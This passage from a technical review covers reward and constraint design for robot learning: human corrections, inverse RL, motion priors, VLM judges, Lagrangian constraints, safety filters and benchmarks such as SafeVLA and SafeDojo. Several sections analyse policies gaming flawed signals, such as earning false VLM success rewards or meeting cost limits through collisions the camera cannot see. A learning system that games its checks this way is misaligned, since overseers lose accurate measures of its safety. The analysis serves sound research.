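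| RL that keeps actions close to the demonstrations (DAPG) | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Choice between the cloned and the learned action at each step (IBRL) | 75 | 0 | 95 |
| Demonstrations mixed into the RL data, without corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Jianlan Luo and colleagues attribute their result to an algorithm that uses human data without being constrained by it. The table only partly supports this. Without corrections, mixing in 200 demonstrations gave an average of 49%, below IBRL's 57%. The improvement on the two assembly tasks came from the corrections, probably because they show the robot what to do in situations its own mistakes create.

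HIL-SERL remains vulnerable to errors in its reward classifier, which is usually right on more than 95% of test examples. Even if the classifier wrongly detected success in only 1% of images, with independent errors, an unfinished attempt with 100 images would have a 63% chance of earning a reward. Its developers collect extra examples of such errors when they occur. The demonstrations offer little protection, because the policy still maximizes whatever the classifier rewards.

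Later systems, such as ConRFT and HAPO, use human corrections to fine-tune VLAs. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes this line of work for using RL to learn the whole task instead of separating its stages.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

HIL-SERL needs a separate classifier because its demonstrations do not define the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward from demonstrations. It searches for a reward under which no other policy would score higher than the demonstrated behaviour, and a robot can then train on that reward.

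Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best. Neither does adding a shaping term:

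$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation that is zero at the end of a rollout. Over a whole rollout, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$. This term depends only on the starting situation, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount.

The same demonstrations can fit several rewards that lead to different behavior. Suppose that in every demonstration a person opens the middle drawer and leaves the others shut. These recordings fit a reward for opening the middle drawer, a reward for opening any drawer, and a reward for moving the gripper 54 mm away from the cabinet at the height of the middle handle. A policy trained on the second reward may open the upper drawer, and one trained on the third may move the gripper back without holding the handle. Recordings made with other instructions would rule out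 the second reward. Ruling out the third requires a recording in which the gripper slips off the handle, and people usually discard those.

Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by preferring rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the alternatives by a wide margin. A rule like this selects one reward, but the demonstrator may have had a different one in mind. According to *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, inverse RL also typically needs tens to hundreds of expert recordings and has to train a policy repeatedly while it searches for a reward.

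### Scoring how natural a movement looks

A less ambitious use of demonstrations is to learn a reward only for the style of a movement and to write the task reward by hand. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, did this for simulated characters with a method called adversarial motion priors, which robotics groups later adopted. A network called the discriminator receives two consecutive moments of a movement. It learns to output 1 if they come from recordings of people and −1 if they come from the policy. If its output is $D$, the style reward is

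$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2\big)$$

The policy trains on a weighted sum of the task reward and a reward for resembling recorded demonstrations. The recordings don't need to include actions, so motion-capture data is enough.

The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, and this makes it harder to exploit. For a movement that occurs with frequency $p_{\text{data}}$ in the recordings and $p_{\text{policy}}$ in the policy's rollouts, an ideal discriminator outputs

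$$D = \frac{p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}$$

If the two frequencies are equal, $D$ is 0 and the reward is 0.75. If the policy makes the movement three times as often as people do, $D$ falls to −0.5 and the reward to 0.44. So if the policy finds an odd movement with a high score and repeats it, the score will drop at the next update.

This protection disappears when the discriminator is no longer trained. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to reach goals and measured how far its movement was from human recordings, on a scale where 1 is the distance between samples of the recordings. With a discriminator that trained alongside the policy, the distance was 1.9. With a frozen discriminator from a steering task, it was 316, compared with 233 for a policy with no style reward. Results with the frozen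 discriminator varied widely over three runs, so it may not be worse than having no style reward, but it clearly did not keep the movement close to the recordings.

A frozen discriminator can still be useful if the policy has few ways to exploit it. *ASE* (2022) reports that exploitation largely disappeared when a second policy, already trained to move naturally, turned the main policy's choices into joint movements.

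The discriminator's inputs also matter. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from them, a character meant to roll along the ground sometimes stayed there in a fixed pose. Even with velocities included, a character meant to do a front flip could end up shuffling forwards, which avoided a fall.

The recordings also limit what the policy can do. Peng and colleagues trained a character to move at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. It earned 90% of the maximum task reward with recordings of walking, running and jogging, but 46% with recordings of walking alone, because it never learned to run.

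### Motion priors on humanoid robots

Recent work on humanoids has mostly tried to make the style reward depend on what the robot is doing. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one discriminator for walking and another for getting up after a fall, each with its own recordings. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) also has a separate discriminator for recovery, and gives the other one the commanded speed so that one network covers both walking and running. *T-GMP* (2026) adds a height map of the ground to the discriminator's input, because an ordinary discriminator can merge different styles into one.

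Other groups replace the discriminator with a generative model that they train in advance and then freeze. Cheng and colleagues blend the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement with random noise, then use the model to remove the noise. This produces a similar but more natural movement, and the style reward is higher the closer the robot's movement is to it. The amount of noise matters because the model returns the robot's own movement if there is too little, which makes the reward uninformative, and an unrelated movement if there is too much.

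One frozen model worked for both goal reaching and steering, with distances of 5.4 and 4.0. A discriminator trained from scratch for each task gave better results, but with the frozen model, training the policy doesn't require the original recordings.

Information about the task made a larger difference than the type of model. In simulated tennis, a G1 policy trained with the frozen model hit 7% of balls when the model was based only on how people move, and 81% when the model also received the point, direction and time of the intended contact. Giving the same information to a discriminator raised the hit rate of the policy trained with it from 3% to 59%. A general style reward does not discourage a good swing at the wrong moment, because the swing still looks natural.

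Cheng and colleagues also restricted the style reward to the robot's legs. The legs stayed close to the recordings, but the upper body's distance from the recordings rose from 17 to 735. All the policies reached their goals, so this difference did not show up in the task reward.

The designer still has to decide how much weight to give the style reward. Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards equally. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which uses 127 recordings of human walking, weights the task reward at 0.9 and the style reward at 0.1. With these weights, a gain of 0.11 in the task reward offsets the loss of the entire style reward.

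For some movements, the best weight may be zero. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a discriminator for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running and jumping. They argue that human recordings would discourage the large, fast movements that running and jumping require. All five gaits worked on a physical robot. However, their training curves compare goose-stepping with the discriminator to jumping without it, so they do not separate the discriminator's effect from the difference between the gaits.

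Human movement is also a poor guide to forces, because motion capture records only positions. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the discriminator momentum, contact forces and the motion of the centre of mass, and took the reference movements from an optimization program instead of people. At an 80% success rate, their humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than with an ordinary motion prior, and it recovered in about half the time. Such a discriminator might also discourage movements that strain the motors, though the team designed it for balance.

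### Correcting a judge with demonstrations

Demonstrations can also improve a reward from another source. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* begins with a simulated arm that had to assemble a nut. The only reward came from a VLM that checked at every step whether the task was complete. It often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the policy collected more and more of this false reward without completing the assembly.

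The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training begins. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person or a simulator has marked when the task is complete. Each demonstration of $T$ steps provides $T$ clips, all starting at the beginning and each ending one step later than the one before. Most of these clips show an unfinished task, so even a perfect demonstration supplies many examples on which the VLM should output 0.

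A second VLM receives the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the judge's errors, and proposes a new instruction. The software keeps the new version if it improves the score

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

and repeats this 100 times. The weight of 0.01 means that losing every true positive costs no more than one additional percentage point of false positives. An instruction that makes the judge always output 0 therefore scores 1.00, when a perfect one scores only 1.01. The search tends to get stuck at such instructions, so the team runs it ten times and takes the best result.

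For a task in which the arm had to move a can, the original instruction produced false positives on 26.1% of the unfinished clips. The new one reduced this to zero, but the share of finished clips that the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. This is usually a good trade, because false positives reward the policy for behaviour that doesn't complete the task. If the judge misses successes at random, success still receives an average reward of 0.69 and failure receives none, so the policy has the right incentive and only learns more slowly.

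These figures come from the same three demonstrations that the search used, so they probably overstate the judge's accuracy on new rollouts. Policy training is a better test. On four simulated tasks, where the judge assessed each attempt once at the end, the new instructions raised success by up to 40% compared with the original ones. RoboReward-8B, which had worked on a real arm in its developers' tests, did not produce a successful policy on any of the four tasks.

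On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, policies trained with Demo2Reward did about as well as those trained with a hand-defined success signal. After about 100 attempts, their success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. This was the only physical task, and each reward was tested in three training runs.

Some of the new instructions describe the scene incorrectly. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because this matches how the VLM interprets the image. A person reading the instruction would want to correct it, but the correction might make the judge worse. An instruction that depends on the VLM's misreadings may also stop working if the lighting or camera changes, and the paper acknowledges the risk of overfitting to a few demonstrations.

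Demo2Reward also corrects only the errors that demonstrations can reveal. A recording of someone opening the middle drawer shows many moments before that drawer is open, but none in which the upper drawer is open instead. Demo2Reward could therefore stop a judge from reporting success too early but still leave it unable to tell the drawers apart.

### Rewards for each stage of a task

Long tasks benefit from a reward before the end, and demonstrations divided into stages can supply one. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called REDS. Each moment of a recording gets a stage number, such as 1 for gripping a table leg and 2 for inserting it. A network learns to recognise the stage from video and to output a reward that rises within each stage and from one stage to the next.

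REDS compares its network's output with the stage numbers using a distance that ignores differences in scale and shaping, which are ambiguities of inverse RL that don't change the optimal policy. The network can therefore give useful intermediate rewards without reproducing the stage numbers exactly.

Expert recordings alone were not enough to train the reward, so Kim and colleagues trained a policy on the first version, collected the policy's imperfect attempts and added them to the training data. For each stage, they used the expert recordings to set a minimum similarity between the video and the stage's written description. If an attempt fell below this minimum, the software marked the stage as failed and gave no credit for later stages. In simulation, policies learned better from the reward after this step.

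They then trained a real arm to attach a leg to a table, using 300 expert recordings and 200 imperfect attempts for the reward. Over 150 practice attempts, the average number of stages the robot completed rose from 1.10 to 2.45. With DrS, an earlier method that trains a discriminator for each stage, the average rose only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person told the system which stage the robot had reached. Each average comes from 20 trials.

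REDS has trouble detecting small changes, such as a leg turning as the robot screws it in. Someone also has to define the stages, and rewarding each stage can lead a policy to stop at an easy one. Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier reward models, which gave too much reward for picking up the leg and too little for inserting and tightening it.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

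The fourth use of demonstrations is to keep the policy near behaviour that people have already shown to be acceptable. DAPG does this by pulling the policy's actions towards the demonstrated ones. In HIL-SERL's comparison, DAPG succeeded in 33% of trials on average, only slightly more than plain behaviour cloning at 31%. If the demonstrations do not solve the task reliably, a policy that stays near them will not either.

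A policy that imitates demonstrations will also work at the demonstrators' pace. On the car dashboard task, the policy trained to imitate demonstrations and corrections took 20.3 seconds per attempt, while HIL-SERL's policy took 8.8 seconds.

A KL penalty is more flexible, but it offers little protection against a harmful behaviour that is already common. If the reference policy does something with probability $p$, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of at least

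$$\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The cloned drawer policy succeeds 17.2% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. A policy that always succeeds would have a KL divergence from it of at least 1.76 nats, and one that always opens the wrong drawer would have at least 1.96. Because these minimums are so similar, the choice between the two behaviors depends almost entirely on the reward. A heavier penalty can therefore slow the exploitation of a wrong reward but can't correct the reward.

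The penalty gives better protection against behaviour that the reference policy almost never produces. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million under that policy would incur a penalty of at least 13.8. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that is equally rare, so a policy under a heavy penalty is unlikely to discover a safer grip that no demonstrator tried.

Demonstrations provide the least information about rare hazards. If a child reaches into the drawer once in 1,000 uses, a set of 50 demonstrations has only about a 5% chance of including an example. Skilled demonstrators also avoid dangerous situations, so their recordings show even fewer of them. If a demonstrator never presses on the cabinet with more than 20 newtons, the recordings are as consistent with a limit of 50 newtons as with one of 500, so the designers have to set the limit themselves.

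## Constraints and safety filters

When demonstrations do not reveal how hard a robot may press, designers can set a limit themselves and train the policy to respect it. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Every step produces a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

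Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward of a rollout, $J_c$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit. A robot with several costs, such as collisions and overheating, has a separate limit for each.

### A penalty that adjusts during training

RL algorithms maximize a single number, so many methods turn the limit back into a penalty. The policy trains on its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is a weight called the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of rollouts, the software compares the average cost $\hat J_c$ with the limit and updates the multiplier:

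$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast $\lambda$ changes. If the policy exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and violations are penalized more heavily. If the policy stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can pursue more reward. The designer sets the limit and training searches for a penalty weight that meets it, whereas with a fixed penalty the designer has to guess that weight.

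Suppose a robot has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, the careful one earns 2 at a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the fast policy scores $10 - 5\lambda$ and the careful one scores 2. The fast policy scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 1.6, but it breaks the limit. Above 1.6, the careful policy scores higher and uses none of the allowed cost. At 1.6 both score 2, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

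The limit itself can. A robot that uses the fast policy with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $5p$, which stays within the limit up to $p = 0.4$. The constrained optimum therefore uses the fast policy 40% of the time and earns

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 2 = 5.2$$

The multiplier of 1.6 is also the rate at which reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 would let the robot use the fast policy 60% of the time and increase its reward by 1.6.

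With a step size of 0.05, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 after a batch from the fast policy and falls by 0.10 after a batch from the careful one. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1.6, it oscillates around that value, and the changes balance when 40% of the batches come from the fast policy. This is the right mixture averaged over training, but the policy saved at the end could be either one. A neural network changes more gradually and may settle between the two. Engineers should still measure the cost of the policy they intend to use, because it can violate the constraint even when the average over training satisfies it.

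### Whether an average is safe enough

Using the fast policy 40% of the time is acceptable if the cost measures damage that adds up, such as motor wear. If a cost of 5 represents a blow that injures someone, the careful rollouts don't make up for the injury.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by counting violations. If the cost is 1 whenever the arm presses on a person with more than 60 newtons, gentle presses can no longer offset hard ones. The robot may still exceed 60 newtons occasionally unless the limit on violations is zero. A low violation rate is also hard to verify, because an engineer needs about 3,000 rollouts without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 rollouts has one. If the designer discounts costs as well as rewards, later violations count for less.

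Other methods replace the limit on an average with something stricter or simpler:

| Method | What the designer sets | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A price per violation | During training | Nothing about how many violations remain |
| Lagrange multiplier | A limit on average cost | During training | The average stays within the limit if training converges and the cost is accurate |
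| Termination | The share of future reward that a violation forfeits | During training | No particular limit, but violations rarely pay |
| Run-time filter | A region the robot must not enter | At every action | The robot stays out if its map and motion model are accurate and a safe action exists |

### Replacing reward terms on walking robots

Constraints can also reduce the work of tuning rewards. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) note that rewards for walking robots often have ten or more terms and often take several months to tune. They expressed hardware limits and walking style as more than ten constraints, which left three reward terms. They had to adjust only one reward coefficient to train controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot.

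A constraint is easier to set than a penalty weight because it has a physical meaning. An engineer can read a joint's range from the robot's description file, and one constraint on the rhythm of a trot suits four-legged robots of any size. A penalty weight depends on all the other reward terms, so it may need retuning for each robot. Counting only the single coefficient left to tune understates the remaining effort, though, because someone still has to choose the constraints and their limits.

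For each constraint, Kim and colleagues added $\log(d - J_c)$ to the objective, where $d$ is the limit and $J_c$ is the policy's average cost. They chose this over Lagrange multipliers, which they describe as sensitive to their starting values and often unstable. With a limit of 2, the added term pushes the policy away from the limit ten times more strongly at an average cost of 1.9 than at 1. The logarithm is undefined if the policy already exceeds the limit, so the method adapts the limits to the current policy and guides it towards the permitted region.

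### Taking away future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, proposed a simpler method, constraints as terminations. When the robot violates a constraint, it loses part of all the reward it could still earn. The lost share is

$$\delta = p_{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c}{c_{\max}},\,1\right)$$

where $c$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, $c_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest excess in recent batches, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest share the robot can lose. If it violates several constraints at once, only the largest $\delta$ counts.

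If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 N m when the largest recent excess, $c_{\max}$, is 2 N m and $p_{\max}$ is 0.25, the robot loses 6% of its future reward. If it does this for ten steps in a row, it loses almost half. As the policy improves, $c_{\max}$ shrinks, and the same excess removes a larger share of future reward. The simulation continues after a violation, so the policy can learn to recover.

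The rewards must not be negative, or the robot could increase its total reward by violating constraints, just as it can by falling early. Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_{\max}$ to 1 for hard foot impacts and for collisions of the knees or body. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot could explore freely at first. This early freedom mattered, because policies that lost all future reward after any violation never learned to walk.

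On flat ground in simulation, the trained policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an earlier constrained method, and earned more reward. The team handled more than 60 constraint terms by changing a few lines of PPO. The policy also controlled a real four-legged robot, Solo-12, as it climbed stairs, crossed a slope and went over a high platform.

A rate of 0.5% is low, but it amounts to 0.3 seconds of excess torque per minute. Terminations, like penalties, discourage violations without ruling them out. Each violation forfeits a share of the robot's expected remaining reward, so one that forfeits 6% is still worthwhile if it raises that reward by more than about 7%. In a task with a fixed end, such as opening a drawer, the deterrent also weakens once the robot has collected most of its reward.

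### Changing unsafe actions at run time

Penalties and terminations shape the policy during training, but the finished policy can still output a dangerous action. A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out. One common type uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. It could be the distance from the gripper to a glass. The filter requires

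$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-k)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < k \le 1$$

and picks the action closest to the policy's that satisfies this inequality. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the glass, $k$ is 0.2 and the policy tries to move 5 cm straight towards it. The filter allows 2 cm. From 8 cm it allows 1.6 cm, and after ten such steps the gripper is still 1.1 cm away. Movements away from the glass pass through unchanged. The heat penalty on the Olaf robot has a similar form, but a policy can accept a penalty and overheat anyway, whereas a filter replaces the action.

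The guarantee holds only if the filter has the right positions. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a filter for VLAs that encloses each object in an ellipsoid and updates its position 20 times a second. The filter treats every object as an obstacle except the one the policy is reaching for, which it identifies from the parts of the image that most influence the policy's actions. If no safe action exists, the arm stops.

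They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with an added obstacle, and created a new version in which the obstacle moves. For comparison, they ran a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. These are averages over four groups of tasks:

| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Position updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
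| Still, near the target | Rollouts with a collision | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| | Success without a collision | 12% | 63% | 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | Rollouts with a collision | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| | Success without a collision | 20% | 56% | 54% |
| Moving | Rollouts with a collision | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| | Success without a collision | 21% | 26% | 56% |

When the obstacle moved, the fixed filter was almost useless because it kept the gripper away from the obstacle's old position. The updated filter still allowed collisions in at least about a quarter of rollouts, possibly in part because it protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

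A filter can also push the arm into positions from which the policy has not learned to continue. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced SafeLIBERO, presents a barrier filter called AEGIS. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares AEGIS with a method that corrects the action for safety while the policy is still generating it, so later generation steps can adapt to the corrections. With the same VLA, the new method avoided collisions in 83% of rollouts and completed 82% of tasks, while AEGIS avoided collisions in 78% and completed 68%. On long tasks, AEGIS completed only 44%.

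### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used a Lagrange multiplier to train a VLA for a mobile robot in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one from elsewhere in the home. Hazards included narrow corners, fragile items close together, a knife near a table edge and a hot stove. Most violations added 1 to the cost for every step they lasted, so a robot that kept pushing against a door built up a high total.

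All the policies in this table started from the same imitation-trained model, and each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per rollout:

| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| RL for task success (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
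| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA's safety cost was about 80 to 95% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher on every task. In a separate test, the adjustable multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit. SafeVLA's highest cost in any rollout was 1/35 of FLaRe's, although a limit on average cost does not require the worst rollouts to improve.

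Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost after training, which is about 2.3 for finding objects, rather than basing it on a safety standard. FLaRe's cost for fetching was high enough that the fetching robot still averaged about eight violations per rollout under this limit. The result also depended on hazards appearing in training. When the team trained in simple one-room scenes without them, the cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%. Changing the colours in the scene raised the cost of picking up objects from 0.4 to 1.8. The team also demonstrated a policy on a real two-armed robot but did not report success or violation rates.

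In scenes where the task was almost impossible, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA's constrained robot often searched briefly and then stopped moving, which is sensible if there is nothing to find. But a policy that gave up on feasible tasks would also have a low cost. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of choosing safer actions for trained SafeVLA policies, therefore reports cost together with success and rollout length.

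*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing average cost tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method estimates whether the robot can still avoid danger from its current state. When the robot can, the policy trains for reward, but near danger it trains only to recover. Across five benchmarks, this method reduced cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

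### SafeDojo

A robot that learns to avoid collisions by trial and error has to collide first. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves these trials into a world model, a network that predicts video of the results of a robot's actions. A classifier scores task progress in the predicted frames, and another network estimates the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. The average of the 16 highest probabilities in a rollout is its collision risk score. The policy trains with a Lagrange multiplier to keep this score within a limit of 0.2, using a step size of 0.05.

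The developers trained their networks on simulated rollouts, half of which included collisions, and compared several methods on SafeLIBERO and on a real Franka arm. Every method started from the same VLA, trained on collision-free demonstrations. WMPO and WoVR also train in a world model but have no safety constraint. The simulation figures are for obstacles near the target, and a safe success is a task completed without a collision.

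| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: no collision | Simulation: safe success | Real arm: success | Real arm: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52% | 64% | 39% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS filter | 32% | 82% | 29% | 18% | 16% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54% | 61% | 40% | 36% | 14% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54% | 71% | 45% | 40% | 36% |
| WMPO | 61% | 64% | 45% | 52% | 18% |
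| WoVR | 51% | 60% | 38% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 73% | 53% | 76% | 70% |

On the real arm, WoVR completed 33 of 50 trials, but only 11 without touching the obstacle. SafeDojo completed 38, of which 35 were safe. This is good evidence that the constraint matters, despite the small number of trials. SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA is less general. Safe success in simulation was 49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA when the obstacle stood in the arm's path, a layout that none of the methods had trained on.

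The AEGIS filter avoided the most collisions in simulation but had the lowest safe success rate. On one task, putting a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, the filtered arm always avoided the obstacle but never completed the task. The filter had raised success with another vision-language-action model, so how much it helps depends on the policy it corrects.

SafeDojo's multiplier had little time to adapt, so the designer still had to tune its starting value. Predicted costs cannot go below zero, so each update could lower the multiplier by at most 0.01, and training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. With a starting value of 0.3, keeping the multiplier fixed changed safe success only from 48% to 46%.

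### Who measures the cost

Outside a simulator, costs are as hard to measure as rewards. VLMs are an attractive way to measure costs because they might recognize danger before a collision. ShieldVLA, for example, learns from safety scores that a VLM assigns.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, tried this with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. They trained simulated cars with a multiplier and scored the camera images against captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They used the average danger score to update the multiplier and added a bonus to the reward based on a separate score for safe driving. They reported that the danger score rose before collisions and that the method made driving safer.

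*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a later paper by the same team, contradicts the claim about anticipation. It tested whether any of the CLIP scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a car hit a barrier, and found that all of them were lower on average before contact. Even a perfect warning would have been lost, because the update averaged over whole episodes, which removes the timing. The danger score also had almost no weight in the update. It averaged 0.624 against a reference level of 0.5, and the update multiplied the difference by 0.01, which is equivalent to lowering the cost limit from 25 to 24.999.

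Adding CLIP made driving safer in one setting. On the hardest map, which was the largest and had the densest traffic, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. That share rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest map and hardly changed on the medium one. The earlier paper had found an improvement on the medium map and none on the hardest, so the effect is not stable. Some of the safer cars also barely drove. On the hardest map, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

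*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), also by Tetteh and Fleming, examines what such a score responds to. They applied it to recordings of cars whose policies had never received it. The score is the image's similarity to four safe captions minus its similarity to four dangerous ones. It fell about 20 steps before contact, as a hazard warning would, but the fall was large when obstacles were far away and unclear when they were near. Reversing the meaning of the safe captions left the fall almost unchanged, while captions about unrelated scenes turned it into a rise. A score based only on what all eight captions had in common, a racing car on a track, reproduced 73% of the effect. The score mostly measured how much the image still looked like the scene in the captions, so it fell when the car was leaving the track.

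They also trained new policies with CLIP's confidence, which scales the reward bonus, held constant. Of the resulting episodes, 17.6% were very costly, compared with 19.2% with the real confidence and 28.1% without CLIP. The difference from training without CLIP was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, but the gain clearly did not require the confidence to change with the image. A nearly constant bonus per step may work like the survival bonus for walking robots, though Tetteh and Fleming did not test this.

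These experiments used simulated cars and mainly one model, so they do not show that every learned cost is unreliable. SafeDojo's contact network, which learned from labelled collisions, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97 on new data. But a lower collision rate after training does not prove that a cost signal detects danger. A team can test whether it does by using the signal to score recordings from policies that never trained on it, and by replacing the signal with a constant to see whether the collision rate still falls.

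### Exploiting the measured cost

A policy can exploit an inaccurate cost in the same way as an inaccurate reward. Suppose the earlier robot, with its fast and careful policies, also has a third policy that is as fast as the first but hits things with its elbow, outside the camera's view. This policy earns a reward of 10 at a true cost of 5, but its measured cost is only 1. Since that is below the limit of 2, the constrained optimum is to use the third policy every time. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the true cost is two and a half times the limit.

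The limit helped cause this outcome, since without one, training would not have favored hidden collisions over visible ones. A missed violation adds no reward by itself, so it becomes more common only if it helps the robot collect reward. Collisions often do help, because the shortest path may lead through an obstacle. False alarms make a robot passive. If a faulty sensor reports a cost of 3 in every rollout, no policy can meet a limit of 2, and the multiplier keeps rising until the reward hardly affects what the robot learns.

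SafeDojo's results include a mild case of a policy meeting its cost limit without reliably avoiding contact. On the task used to tune the multiplier, the predicted cost was 0.10, half the permitted 0.2, yet the policy touched the obstacle in 28% of simulated rollouts. The cost is averaged over 16 steps, so short contacts add little to it, and the network does not estimate force. The developers acknowledge that meeting the limit in the world model does not show that the robot meets it in use.

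A team can adapt the check used on reward models in the drawer experiments to costs. The team can use a force sensor or hand labels to look for real violations that get a low measured cost, especially those that also earn a high reward.

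## Post-training pipelines that combine these signals

A policy trained on demonstrations can often do a job, but slowly and with mistakes. To improve it, developers continue training on the robot's own attempts, and must decide how to combine rewards, demonstrations, human corrections and constraints. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence did this for a VLA that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes with two arms. The method is called RECAP, short for RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies.

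### RECAP from start to finish

The VLA first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The team then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task, such as making a double espresso. Next, the robot practises the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. People label every finished attempt as a success or a failure.

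The label and the length of the attempt determine the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took, and a failed attempt also receives a large penalty. A value network learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. When an attempt is going well, the network's output is roughly minus the number of steps left.

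The software then calculates the advantage of each action, which measures whether the next 50 steps went better than the value network $V$ predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose the network predicts 600 remaining steps, then 530 after the robot takes 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 530 + 600 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the expected pace. If the robot instead fumbles the coffee filter and the second prediction is 620, the advantage is −70.

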